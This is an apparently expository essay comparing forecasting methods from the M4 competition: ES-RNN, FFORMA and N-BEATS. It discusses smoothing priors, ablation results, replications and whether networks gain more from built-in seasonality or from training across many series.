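$$\ell_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+12}=\beta\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)s_t .$$

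These are the Holt-Winters formulas without the slope. Each month's factor moves part of the way towards that month's latest ratio of sales to level.

Suppose that training has settled on $\alpha=0.5$, a $\beta$ close to 0 and the true seasonal factors for the lemonade shop. The level in the last December is 1,340, the same as for SES. ES-RNN then divides each month in the input window by its own seasonal factor and by this latest level, and takes the logarithm, which limits the influence of extreme values:

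$$x_i=\log\frac{y_i}{\ell_T\,s_i}.$$

The network receives these numbers and a label for the category of the series, such as finance or industry. It outputs one number $z_h$ for each future month, all at once. Multiplying the level and season back in gives the forecasts:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=\ell_T\,s_{T+h}\,e^{z_h}.$$

In the table, the year 3 rows run from left to right, from sales to network inputs. The year 4 rows run from right to left, from network outputs to forecasts. These outputs come from a network that predicts the growth of 10 bottles a month will continue.

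| Month | Sales | Factor | Sales ÷ factor | ÷ 1,340 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 3 | 992 | 0.8 | 1,240 | 0.925 | −0.078 |
| July, year 3 | 1,690 | 1.3 | 1,300 | 0.970 | −0.030 |
| December, year 3 | 1,215 | 0.9 | 1,350 | 1.007 | 0.007 |
| January, year 4 | 1,088 | 0.8 | 1,360 | 1.015 | 0.015 |
| July, year 4 | 1,846 | 1.3 | 1,420 | 1.060 | 0.058 |
| December, year 4 | 1,323 | 0.9 | 1,470 | 1.097 | 0.093 |

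The network can predict less than full growth. If it outputs 0.054 for the coming December instead of 0.093, the forecast is 1,273, the same as the damped trend's. ES-RNN keeps the classical prior about seasonality but not the one about trend. The network can instead learn from other series how quickly growth usually fades.

Dividing by the latest level also avoids the problem that Patil's networks had with growing series. Smyl points out that if we rescale each series to run from 0 to 1, a series that grows from 100 to 110 looks much like one that grows from 100 to 200. Dividing by the level preserves that difference and doesn't limit how high the forecast can go.

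### Joint training

A training example consists of an input window and the 18 months that follow it. With a twelve-month window, the shop's 36 months provide only seven complete examples, so the network depends on the other series. To compute the error for each month, the method divides the true value by the same level and factor, takes the logarithm, and measures the gap between the result and the network's output. The level and factor cancel, which leaves $|\log(y/\hat y)|$, roughly the percentage error of the final forecast. For the shop's March, with sales of 1,230 and a forecast of 1,242, this is 0.97%, the same as its sMAPE term. Smyl found in tests that the forecasts were too high on average, so for monthly data he weighted overshooting by 0.51 and undershooting by 0.49.

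Gradient descent then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. These parameters include the network's weights and the series' own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and twelve starting factors. The deseasonalising therefore changes after each pass through the data, and so do the network's inputs. Smyl's argument for this is that a separate deseasonalising procedure was not designed to help a network forecast, and is likely to be least reliable at the end of the series, where the forecast begins.

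Smyl also added a penalty to the error to keep the level smooth. For monthly data, the penalty is 50 times the average squared difference between consecutive monthly changes in the logarithm of the level. Without a smooth level, the network tended to fit spurious seasonal patterns instead of predicting the trend. Smyl thought it conceivable that he would not have won without this penalty.

The network is a stack of dilated LSTMs. A layer with a dilation of 12 takes its memory from twelve months earlier instead of from the previous month. The monthly network has layers with dilations of 1, 3, 6 and 12, so Smyl built the length of the year into both the network and the smoothing formulas.

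ES-RNN has both local and global parameters. Each monthly series has 14 parameters of its own, for a total of 672,000 across M4's 48,000 monthly series. The shared network has roughly 75,000 weights if its window is twelve months long. So most of the parameters are local, but each set of 14 is learned from only one series.

The final forecast is an average of many forecasts. Smyl averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes of each training run, then averaged over six to nine runs with different random starting weights. For monthly and quarterly data, each run split the set of series into two halves and trained a separate model on each half. For the other frequencies, he used what he called an ensemble of specialists, which trains about five models side by side, repeatedly reassigns each series to the three or four models that fit it best, and averages their forecasts.

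### FFORMA, the runner-up

*FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2018) used machine learning in a more limited role, to decide how much weight to give each of nine existing forecasting methods. These included ARIMA, ETS, Theta, some naive forecasts and a small neural network.

*An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) sets out the steps. FFORMA holds back the end of each training series and computes 42 features of the rest, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. It runs all the methods and records their errors on the part held back. Boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, then learn to turn the features into weights. For a new series, FFORMA computes the features, gets the weights from the trees and averages the forecasts accordingly. *Improving Accuracy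 Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) gives the quantity that the trees minimise:

$$\sum_n\sum_m w_m(f_n)\,L_m(f_n),$$

where $f_n$ is the set of features of series $n$, $w_m$ is the weight on method $m$ and $L_m$ is that method's error on the series.

This formula adds up the methods' separate errors, which is not the same as the error of the combined forecast. Suppose the shop sells 1,270 bottles in its fourth December. Holt's forecast of 1,323 is 53 too high, and the SES forecast of 1,206 is 64 too low. With equal weights the formula gives 58.5, but the average of the two forecasts misses by only 5.5. If the features always revealed the best method, minimizing the formula would put all the weight on that method. FFORMA spreads its weights because the features are an imperfect guide, and its training does not take into account the benefit of errors cancelling out.

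According to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022), FFORMA's OWA was 14% lower than that of a plain average of the nine methods. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the learned weights, since few forecasters would give the naive methods the same weight as the others.

### The standings and the organisers' conclusion

Oreshkin and colleagues list the best M4 entry of each type, along with the one that came third:

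| Entry | Type | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | hybrid of smoothing and a network | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| FFORMA | mostly statistical methods, weighted by machine learning | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| ProLogistica | weighted ensemble of statistical methods | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri | best pure statistical method | 11.986 | 0.861 |
| Trotta | best pure machine learning | 12.894 | 0.915 |

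The organisers concluded in *The M4 Competition* that "hybrid approaches and combinations of method are the way forward". Makridakis and Smyl repeated this for managers in INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*, adding that statistical and machine-learning methods are each of limited value alone. Their reasons were that combinations filled most of the top places, pure machine-learning entries did badly, and ES-RNN's sMAPE was nearly 10% lower than Comb's, which they called the biggest surprise. The top two entries also produced accurate 95% prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Forecasting methods usually make these intervals too narrow, and Makridakis and Smyl knew of no earlier methods that had got them right.

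The standings are better evidence for combining forecasts than for hybrids. ProLogistica's all-statistical ensemble finished only 0.003 behind FFORMA, so machine-learned weights gained little over a good set of statistical ones. The case for putting a network and a statistical model inside one forecaster rests mainly on ES-RNN, which finished 0.020 ahead of ProLogistica. But an unusually skilled forecaster, who had already won a 2016 competition with recurrent networks, built ES-RNN, and we can't tell from one entry how much of its lead came from the design and how much from that skill.

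In *The M4 forecasting competition*, Google data scientists Fry and Brundage (2019) agreed that the future of forecasting lay in "smart combinations" such as the top two entries, and not just in averaging. But they doubted that M4 was typical of business forecasting. They compared it with a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle, which used 145,000 daily series of visits to Wikipedia pages. Those series were more random and less seasonal than M4's, and a recurrent network won. They suggested that this difference may have been a key reason for the different outcomes, and that the lack of background information about M4's series may also have held machine learning back. If they are right, the organisers' conclusion applies best to series with clear seasonal structure.

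### Does the design carry over to other data?

Oreshkin and colleagues objected that Smyl had crafted ES-RNN by hand for each part of M4, which would make it hard to use elsewhere. His settings for point forecasts show what they meant:

| Frequency | Season length | Dilations | Level penalty | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | none | 1, 6 (attention) | 0 | specialists |
| Quarterly | 4 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 80 | two halves |
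| Monthly | 12 | 1, 3, 6, 12 | 50 | two halves |
| Weekly | 52 | 1, 52 (attention) | 100 | specialists |
| Daily | 7 | 1, 3, 7, 14 | 100 | specialists |
| Hourly | 24 and 168 | 1, 4, 24, 168 | 10 | specialists |

"Attention" here means that a layer uses a weighted average of several past memories instead of one.

Smyl had already conceded that he had probably over-fitted the architecture to his own tests, but he added that many of the choices mattered little. He thought a more standard stack would almost certainly have worked for monthly data, and he reported that any memory size above 30 did well and that changing the penalty by half made no big difference. He published no scores for these alternatives. He also acknowledged that ES-RNN did poorly on daily and weekly series, and traced this to the smoothing coefficients, which were still changing when training ended. Tripling their learning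 rate brought accuracy on those series up to that of the best benchmarks. So the way he had trained the statistical half of the model explains at least part of what looked like a failure to generalise.

New data are a better test of the method. Dudek, Pełka and Smyl (2020), in *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model*, used the monthly design, with the same four dilations, to forecast electricity demand in 35 European countries for each month of 2014. The hybrid's average percentage error was 4.48%, compared with 5.05% for ETS, 5.65% for ARIMA and 6.11% for a plain LSTM. This was a clear success without a redesign, but the test covered only one year, and Smyl had already tuned the network for monthly data.

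However, much simpler hybrids did slightly better. One averaged what had followed similar stretches of the past, and used ETS to forecast the next year's mean and spread. Its error was 4.37%, compared with 5.00% without ETS. Adding ETS also reduced an MLP's error from 5.27% to 4.80%, but slightly increased a fuzzy-logic network's, from 6.18% to 6.32%. These comparisons are more informative than the one with the plain LSTM, which lacked the hybrid's preprocessing and three levels of averaging as well as its smoothing equations. They suggest that a statistical model often helps a learned one, and that the two need not be trained together.

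Researchers have kept the idea of combining smoothing with recurrent networks but changed the components, so the principle has carried over better than any one model. *ES-dRNN* (Smyl, Dudek and Pełka, 2021) presents a new version for short-term electricity demand, which has three overlapping seasonal patterns. *A new hybrid neural network based on gated recurrent unit* (Kolemen, Egrioglu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two more combinations.

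FFORMA faces a similar objection. *FRANS* (2022) notes that FFORMA's designers had the M3 and M4 series in mind, and arguably chose its features for them too. But the method doesn't depend heavily on those features. *Forecasting with time series imaging* (2019) replaced them with features extracted automatically from images of the series, and scored a MASE of 1.57 on M4, against 1.54 for the original.

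### Smoothing equations, shared network or averaging?

Smyl's paper has no table of scores with each ingredient removed in turn, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence, such as the results by frequency. The MASE scores below are from *FFORMPP* (2019), which studies a related feature-based method, and the sMAPE scores are from *Fast ES-RNN* (Redd, Khin and Marini, 2019).

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
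|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN, MASE | 2.98 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 3.45 | 0.89 |
| FFORMA, MASE | 3.06 | 1.11 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 3.34 | 0.81 |
| ES-RNN, sMAPE | 13.18 | 9.68 | 12.13 | – | – | – |
| FFORMA, sMAPE | 13.53 | 9.73 | 12.64 | – | – | – |

ES-RNN's advantage over FFORMA did not simply increase with the amount of seasonal modeling. On yearly data, ES-RNN has no seasonal equation and no level penalty, so smoothing only supplies a level to divide by, yet ES-RNN beat FFORMA by 2.6% on both sMAPE and MASE. On hourly data, where it removes two seasonal patterns, it lost by 9%. Its largest sMAPE lead was 4%, on monthly series, but its MASE lead there was only about 1%. These comparisons don't show how a network without seasonal modeling would have scored, because the methods FFORMA combines also handle seasonality.

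Smyl's earlier work gives more support to the smoothing equations. When he built networks for the M3 data and removed seasonality with a separate statistical procedure, they beat the classical methods on yearly series but not on monthly ones. In M4, his model did the deseasonalising itself and had the best monthly results. However, M4 has 34 times as many monthly series as M3, so the network had far more data to learn from. Smyl reports that replacing the recurrent network with a non-recurrent one would have hurt accuracy more than removing the dilations did, but he gives no figures.

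Redd and colleagues unintentionally ran something close to an ablation when they rebuilt ES-RNN for graphics processors. They kept the smoothing equations, the joint training and the shared dilated network, but left out the level penalty and the attention layer for yearly data. Their yearly sMAPE was 14.42, against 14.85 for Comb and 13.18 for the original, so they kept about a quarter of Smyl's improvement over Comb. On quarterly data they kept about a sixth, even though they had dropped the shortest series, which are often the hardest. Their monthly score of 10.81 was better than Smyl's 12.13, but they had dropped short series there too and gave this as a possible reason. Their version also fitted seasonal factors to yearly data, which have no season, so the missing parts may not explain the whole yearly shortfall. Still, the basic combination of smoothing and a shared network was evidently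 not enough to win M4.

Averaging could account for a gap as large as ES-RNN's winning margin, which was a 2% better OWA than FFORMA's. In Smyl's earlier experiments on M3's monthly data, the ensemble of specialists improved accuracy by around 3%, though the gain varied with the data and the models. Smyl used the specialists on M4's yearly series, so ES-RNN's lead there could have come from them, from the attention layer or from what the network learned about trends. All the top entries averaged several forecasts, so averaging alone can't explain why ES-RNN beat the others, but a better way of averaging might.

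Oreshkin and colleagues later beat the winner's score using shared networks and heavy averaging without smoothing equations, so the equations were not the only way to reach this accuracy.

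## The case that a generic deep network is enough

Oreshkin and colleagues designed N-BEATS to challenge the M4 organisers' conclusion that hybrids and combinations were the way forward. They argue that standard deep-learning parts "are by themselves sufficient to solve a wide range of forecasting problems", without statistical models, hand-made features or domain knowledge. Even if they are right, a prior could still be harmless, or useful when data are scarce. They also built a second version with trend and seasonality designed into it, mainly to give forecasters output they could interpret. The two versions also let readers compare a network that has a prior with one that doesn't.

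### How N-BEATS makes a forecast

N-BEATS is a chain of blocks. Each block takes in a window of values and produces two outputs: a forecast of the next $H$ values, and a "backcast", which is its reconstruction of the window. Block $\ell$ starts with four fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x_\ell+b_1),\quad\dots,\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_4h_3+b_4).$$

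ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Unlike the S-shaped function in the early networks, it has no upper limit, so the forecast can keep growing with the series.

Two more sets of weights turn $h_4$ into two lists of coefficients, $\theta^b$ and $\theta^f$. The block uses these to mix template curves, which together form its "basis":

$$\hat x_\ell=\sum_i\theta^b_i\,v^b_i,\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sum_i\theta^f_i\,v^f_i .$$

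Each $v^b_i$ is a curve as long as the window, and each $v^f_i$ is a curve as long as the horizon. The next block receives whatever the backcast failed to reproduce, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts:

$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell,\qquad \hat y=\sum_\ell\hat y_\ell .$$

Suppose two ideal blocks forecast the lemonade shop's sales, and the first happens to capture the trend. The second block's input for year 3 is that year's sales minus the first block's backcast. The final forecast for year 4 is the sum of the two blocks' forecasts.

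| Month | Sales | Block 1 backcast | Input to block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 3 | 992 | 1,240 | −248 |
| July, year 3 | 1,690 | 1,300 | 390 |
| December, year 3 | 1,215 | 1,350 | −135 |

| Month | Block 1 forecast | Block 2 forecast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 4 | 1,360 | −272 | 1,088 |
| July, year 4 | 1,420 | 426 | 1,846 |
| December, year 4 | 1,470 | −147 | 1,323 |

The blocks add their forecasts instead of multiplying them, so the second block has to learn that the seasonal swings grow with sales. The window contains this information, since January was 200 below the trend in year 1, 224 below in year 2 and 248 below in year 3.

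Training reduces only the error of the summed forecast, not the error of the backcasts. Each block therefore learns to subtract whatever helps the later blocks forecast, and the first block doesn't have to capture the trend at all.

Oreshkin and colleagues speculate that the chain of blocks works a little like fitting a local model. All series share the same weights, but each block adjusts the forecast based on the part of the input window that earlier blocks did not account for. The shared weights would then be a learned fitting procedure, with the window as its small training set. They support this idea by showing that adding blocks improves accuracy, but this is weak evidence because bigger networks often do better for other reasons.

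### The generic and interpretable versions

The generic version learns its template curves along with all its other weights. It has 30 blocks, each with its own weights and 512 units per layer. A network for monthly data therefore has about 25 million weights, while the MLPs in the 2018 comparison had at most 78.

The interpretable version fixes the template curves in advance. It has three trend blocks followed by three seasonality blocks. With time running over the horizon as $t=0,\tfrac1H,\dots,\tfrac{H-1}{H}$, a trend block can only produce

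$$\hat y(t)=\theta_0+\theta_1t+\theta_2t^2,$$

and a seasonality block produces a sum of waves, known as a Fourier series:

$$\hat y(t)=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1\rfloor}\big(\theta_i\cos 2\pi it+\theta'_i\sin 2\pi it\big).$$

This resembles the classical prior of a smooth trend plus a repeating season, but the seasonal part is much weaker than it seems, because the formula does not include the length of the season. For monthly data $H$ is 18, so the waves have periods of 18, 9, 6, 4.5 months and so on, down to 2.25, and none has a period of 12 months.

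The formula also rules out very little. A monthly forecast has 18 numbers, and the waves provide 17 independent curves for building it: a constant, eight cosines and eight sines. The only missing shape is one that alternates up and down every month. A seasonality block could produce something very close to a straight line.

The trend blocks can produce only a level, a slope and a bend, and they come first, which encourages the network to fit slow movements before anything else. But the network as a whole can produce nearly any forecast the generic version can, so a tie between the two would be weak evidence about whether building in the fact that a year has twelve months helps a network.

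The versions also differ in ways unrelated to trend or seasonality. The interpretable version has 256 units per layer in its trend blocks and 2,048 in its seasonality blocks, and blocks of the same kind share weights. Oreshkin and colleagues chose to share weights because the interpretable version did better on validation data that way, while the generic version did better without sharing.

### Accuracy on M4, M3 and tourism data

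Oreshkin and colleagues tested both versions on M4, M3 and a collection of 1,311 yearly, quarterly and monthly tourism series from an earlier competition. They scored the tourism forecasts with MAPE, a percentage error that divides by the actual value alone.

| | M4 OWA, generic | M4 OWA, interpretable | M3 sMAPE, generic | M3 sMAPE, interpretable | Tourism MAPE, generic | Tourism MAPE, interpretable |
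|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.765 | 0.758 | 16.20 | 15.84 | 21.67 | 21.55 |
| Quarterly | 0.800 | 0.807 | 8.92 | 9.03 | 14.71 | 15.22 |
| Monthly | 0.820 | 0.824 | 13.19 | 13.15 | 19.17 | 19.82 |
| Other | 0.822 | 0.849 | 4.19 | 4.30 | – | – |
| All series | 0.797 | 0.798 | 12.47 | 12.43 | 18.47 | 18.97 |

Both versions of N-BEATS beat the M4 winner, ES-RNN, and the best earlier scores on M3 and tourism. Lower scores are better. ES-RNN scored 0.821 on M4, and the best earlier tourism score was 19.35. On M3, Theta scored 13.01 and a newer statistical method held the best earlier score, 12.71. Averaging the two versions of N-BEATS gave 0.795 on M4 and 12.37 on M3.

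In all three collections, the interpretable version was better on yearly data and the generic one was better on quarterly data. We would expect the reverse if the seasonal curves were the useful part, because yearly series have no season. Yearly series are also the shortest, so restricting the model to gentle curves can help most there. The gaps are small, though, and the largest in favour of the interpretable version is about 2%, on M3's yearly series.

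The M3 monthly score is directly relevant to the older dispute because Makridakis and colleagues took their 1,045 series from this set. The generic network scored 13.19 on the raw data, without deseasonalising, compared with 13.85 for Theta. On the yearly M3 data, however, the optimised Theta method beat the generic version with a score of 15.94, and a recurrent network that Smyl and a colleague built in 2016 beat both versions of the deep network with 15.23.

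The interpretable and generic versions can produce similar forecasts, as they do for M19006, a monthly M4 series with two deep troughs, eleven months apart, in its test period. Both versions put the troughs within a month of the right time, and their forecasts never differ by more than 3.5% of the series' peak. Both miss the depth of the second trough by about 24% of the peak. In the interpretable version, the trend blocks supply a slow decline and the seasonality blocks supply the troughs. In the generic version, the early and late blocks each supply some of both. The generic network had learned a yearly pattern but had not separated it from the trend.

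N-BEATS's lead over ES-RNN was fairly broad. Oreshkin and colleagues divided M4 into 31 subsets by frequency and subject, and N-BEATS had a significantly lower sMAPE in 18 of them. However, ES-RNN was ahead on the 10,975 monthly microeconomic series by 0.34 points, with a standard error of 0.03.

They also tested N-BEATS on hourly electricity use and road traffic against three Amazon networks that received the hour of the day and the day of the week as inputs. N-BEATS received only past values. On one split of the data, the generic version's total error was 6.4% of total electricity use, compared with 7% for the best Amazon network. On traffic, the errors were 11.4% and 16.7%. On another split of the traffic data, an Amazon network had a slightly lower error than N-BEATS, 22.5% against 23.0%. Evidently, a network with a long enough window can infer the hour and the weekday from past values.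 It could not infer an upcoming public holiday that way, but the traffic data excluded public holidays.

### Removing the links between blocks

If the generic version needs no prior, some other part of the design must explain why it did so much better than earlier networks. Oreshkin and colleagues looked for it by removing the links between blocks while keeping the number of layers fixed. These are M4 scores for ensembles of 18 networks:

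| Design | OWA, generic | OWA, interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Full N-BEATS | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Only the last block forecasts | 0.811 | 0.808 |
| Every block receives the original window | 0.822 | 0.821 |
| Each block receives the previous backcast, not the remainder | 0.819 | 0.833 |
| Plain deep stack, without subtraction or summing | 1.030 | 0.922 |

The prior, in the form of trend and season curves, helped a lot only when the network was badly connected. Without the links, the generic stack did worse than Naive2, which scores 1. Adding the curves to a stack without links improved the score to 0.922, still behind Comb's 0.898. In the full design, the curves improved the score by only 0.003.

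The plain stack's score of 1.030 in the table probably reflects a failure of training more than a lack of knowledge about time series. In another test, on validation data, a single block of the generic network had an sMAPE of 11.154, only 2% worse than the 10.937 of the full chain of 30. A single block is itself a plain network, with four hidden layers, no links to other blocks and no prior, so this result argues against the idea that a plain network needs a prior and that the links replace it. The plain stack, however, is about 150 layers deep, and very deep networks are hard to train without shortcuts between layers. Image-recognition researchers had already solved this problem with similar links.

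The results by frequency show where the curves helped the plain stack:

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stack, generic | 0.948 | 1.029 | 1.095 | 1.296 |
| Plain stack, interpretable | 0.771 | 0.900 | 1.085 | 1.016 |
| Full N-BEATS, generic | 0.776 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| Full N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.771 | 0.805 | 0.819 | 0.836 |

On yearly data, the curves accounted for the whole difference, and the plain stack matched the full design. On monthly data, the curves made almost no difference. The order of the blocks may explain this. In the plain stack, each block receives only the previous block's backcast, and a trend block's backcast is a parabola, which three numbers describe completely. The seasonality blocks would then have to reconstruct a yearly pattern from those three numbers, which are enough for a short yearly series with a smooth trend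 but far too few for monthly sales. If so, the prior hurt the monthly forecasts by discarding information the later blocks needed. Subtracting the backcast avoids this loss because whatever the parabola misses goes on to the next block.

The two plain stacks also differ in depth, width and weight sharing, so the curves may not explain all of the yearly improvement. The interpretable stack has only six blocks, which alone should make it easier to train than one with 30.

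Another test removed one kind of curve at a time. On validation data, sMAPE was 11.189 with two seasonality blocks, 11.572 with two trend blocks, and 11.040 with one of each. The seasonality blocks did nearly as well alone as with a trend block, as we would expect, since their curves can take almost any shape.

The subtraction resembles detrending, since it removes one component and leaves the rest for later blocks. It also assumes that a forecast is a sum of parts, but the designer does not specify those parts. Giving every block the original window instead of the remainder worsened the generic version's score by only 0.019, and that version still scored about the same as ES-RNN.

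### The assumptions that remain

The generic architecture can fairly be described as having "no time-series-specific components", but some of the choices made in training it contain assumptions about the data.

N-BEATS trains a separate network for each frequency. The monthly network trains only on monthly series, so one step always means one month, and the same month last year is always in the same position in the window. The designers assume that series of the same frequency have something in common, which is a modest prior that every M4 competitor could use. Unlike ES-RNN, N-BEATS did not receive the category of each series.

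Oreshkin and colleagues used six input windows for each frequency, with lengths from two to seven times the horizon. N-BEATS's windows do not depend on the season lengths in this table, which come from Smyl's settings for ES-RNN.

| Frequency | Horizon | Shortest window | Longest window | Season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 8 | 16 | 56 | 4 |
| Monthly | 18 | 36 | 126 | 12 |
| Weekly | 13 | 26 | 91 | 52 |
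| Daily | 14 | 28 | 98 | 7 |
| Hourly | 48 | 96 | 336 | 24 and 168 |

The rule is the same for every frequency and uses only the horizon, which the organisers had set, so it is not a seasonal prior. But it happens to give the monthly network at least three years of data, while the networks in the 2018 comparison received at most five months. On weekly data, the two shortest windows cover less than a year, so the rule does not guarantee a full season.

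A third of the networks used MASE as their loss function, so the designers did supply the season length of twelve months. MASE uses it only as a scaling factor, which changes how much each series counts in training but does not direct the network to any particular month. The other networks trained on sMAPE or MAPE, which contain no season length. All the networks for the tourism data used MAPE, so they achieved their good results there without a season length in the loss.

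For M4's monthly series, Oreshkin and colleagues trained only on forecasts starting in the last 27 months of the available history, and for yearly series, in the last nine years. This builds in a real prior about time series, that the recent past is a better guide to the future than the distant past. Exponential smoothing makes the same assumption by giving recent values more weight. However, Oreshkin and colleagues chose the length of the window on validation data, and for M3's monthly series they made it long enough to cover the whole history.

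The generic network trained for 15,000 steps of 1,024 examples each on M4's monthly data, but for only 20 steps on M3's 645 yearly series. Validation data determined the number of steps. Stopping this early must have done much to keep a network with millions of weights from overfitting, and it assumes nothing about trends or seasons. Makridakis and colleagues had recommended the same precaution in 2018.

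The final forecast for each frequency is the median of an ensemble of 180 networks, one for each combination of six input window lengths, three loss functions and ten random initializations. Averaging forecasts does not impose a prior about the series, and it improves the classical methods too. Oreshkin and colleagues found that an ensemble of 18 networks was only slightly less accurate, and the notes to their released code describe the difference as not significant.

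ES-RNN's forecasts were final before anyone outside the organising team had the M4 answers. Oreshkin and colleagues published N-BEATS in 2019, when the answers and the winners' methods were available. They properly tuned their settings on validation data, but they scored the alternative designs in the ablation on the M4 test set. Doing so gives the network no prior, though it could let researchers favour designs that happen to suit the test data. The M3 and tourism data had been public for even longer. Chatigny, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Forecasting at Scale* that N-BEATS was the core of the second-placed entry in the later M5 competition, which is some reassurance because the entrants did not have the answers.

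Most of the prior knowledge left in the generic network is the sampling frequency and a preference for recent data. This supports the claim that a network can learn trend and seasonality from raw series. The claim that it doesn't need domain knowledge has much less support, because the M3 and M4 series were anonymous.

### Replications and smaller ensembles

Chatigny and colleagues, including Oreshkin, reran N-BEATS with the original code, so this was not an independent check. They also tried smaller ensembles. Zeng, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting*, trained a reduced generic version of N-BEATS for 5,000 steps, with 128 units per layer instead of 512 and only the sMAPE loss.

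| Generic N-BEATS on M4 | Networks per frequency | Losses | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oreshkin and colleagues | 180 | sMAPE, MASE, MAPE | 0.797 |
| Chatigny and colleagues | 180 | sMAPE, MASE, MAPE | 0.798 |
| Oreshkin and colleagues | 18 | sMAPE, MASE, MAPE | 0.803 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 40 | sMAPE | 0.814 |
| Chatigny and colleagues | 6 | MAPE | 0.816 |
| Zeng and colleagues, shortest window only | 10 | sMAPE | 0.827 |

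All but the last beat ES-RNN's 0.821. The scores of 0.814 and 0.816 matter most for the argument about priors, because those networks had no season length in their loss. But the lead over ES-RNN fell from 0.024 with the full ensemble to 0.005 with six networks. Going from six networks with one loss to 18 with three improved the score by more than going from 18 to 180. Some of that larger improvement could come from the MASE loss, either because it uses the season length or because MASE makes up half of the OWA score.

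When Chatigny and colleagues reran the interpretable version, it scored 0.795 with the full ensemble and 0.815 with six networks. The generic version was ahead by 0.001 in the original paper, but the interpretable one was ahead by 0.003 in the rerun, so the overall difference between them is too small to mean much. The rerun did reproduce the pattern by frequency, in which the interpretable version did better on yearly data and the generic one on quarterly data.

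They also tested dividing each input window by its largest value. Both versions did worse, scoring 0.809 for the generic and 0.806 for the interpretable, so the raw size of the values may have held useful information about M4's series. The full generic ensemble took 11,773 minutes, or about eight days, to train on one graphics processor, compared with seven minutes for Theta. Six networks took seven hours.

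Zeng and colleagues report that the smaller version scored 0.845 on quarterly data, barely better than ES-RNN's 0.847 and worse than the original's 0.800. On hourly data it scored 0.464, worse than ES-RNN's 0.440. When they added features that describe the peaks and troughs in each part of the window, its overall OWA improved only from 0.814 to 0.811. The generic network had apparently already learned most of the useful information in those features.

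Single N-BEATS networks do considerably worse than the ensemble. *TimeMixer* (2024) removed the ensemble from its M4 comparison to be fairer to other single models, and its own network then scored best at every frequency. *Time-LLM* (2023) lists N-BEATS with an OWA of 0.896, about level with Comb (0.898) and Theta (0.897). This is probably a single network's score too. That N-BEATS still had a good yearly score of 0.795, but it scored 1.393 on the weekly, daily and hourly series combined, compared with 0.822 for the original. A gap that large suggests poor settings were part of the problem.

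Matos, Roque and Cerqueira (2025) tuned single networks more carefully in *N-BEATS-MOE*. Their networks mixed generic, trend and seasonality blocks, and the reported scores are medians of ten trials. On M3, N-BEATS had an sMAPE of 16.3 on yearly data, against 16.90 for Theta, and 9.01 on quarterly data, against 8.96. On monthly data its sMAPE was at least 13.96, against 13.85. A typical single N-BEATS was thus roughly as accurate as Theta on M3. These networks were at a disadvantage because they were trained on absolute errors of unscaled data, which gives series with large values more influence than they have in sMAPE.

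N-BEATS therefore needed ensembling to beat the best competitors. This does not support the argument that networks need a statistical prior, since ES-RNN and the best statistical entries in M4 were ensembles too. But it narrows the claim that a generic network is enough, because the evidence comes from averaging many such networks trained on a large collection of series.

*N-BEATS neural network for mid-term electricity load forecasting* (2020), which Oreshkin co-wrote, tested the generic version outside the competitions, on electricity demand, without decomposition or preprocessing. N-BEATS beat statistical models, older machine-learning models and hybrids, including one that Dudek and colleagues had developed for this task by combining ETS with a dilated LSTM. It needed one adjustment, a loss that penalises over-forecasts and under-forecasts differently, much like the one Smyl used to correct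 bias in ES-RNN. But N-BEATS learned from all the series together, while every rival except the ETS and LSTM hybrid trained on one series at a time. Its advantage over those rivals may have come from the shared data as much as from the network.

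## Did early networks lack priors or shared data?

The networks that lost to Theta and exponential smoothing in 2018 had two handicaps. They had no built-in trend or seasonal component, apart from what preprocessing supplied, and each had to learn from a single series of 63 to 108 months. The pessimists blamed the missing priors. Smyl put more weight on the lack of shared data, and said cross-learning, his term for training one model on many series, was necessary for machine learning to forecast successfully.

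Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, also blamed a lack of data, but they meant the length of each series. As they gave the methods more observations, the accuracy of the machine-learning methods improved relative to the statistical ones. They concluded that the 2018 result holds only for extremely small samples. A shop with eight years of records can't lengthen its own history, but it may be able to train a model on other shops' records as well.

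A lack of priors and a lack of shared data are closely related diagnoses, since a prior matters most when data are scarce. Researchers need to test whether training on thousands of other series can replace the assumption that a pattern repeats every twelve months.

### The dispute over labels

The names cause part of the confusion. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, argue that the division between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods is probably "tribal". In the M competition papers, "statistical" seems to mean variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, while "machine learning" means either everything else or only neural networks and random forests. The labels don't follow any mathematical property. Damped-trend smoothing, for instance, is nonlinear, while some machine-learning methods are linear. They find it more useful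 to classify methods by, among other things, whether they are local or global, and note that the early, mixed results for networks came mainly from local methods.

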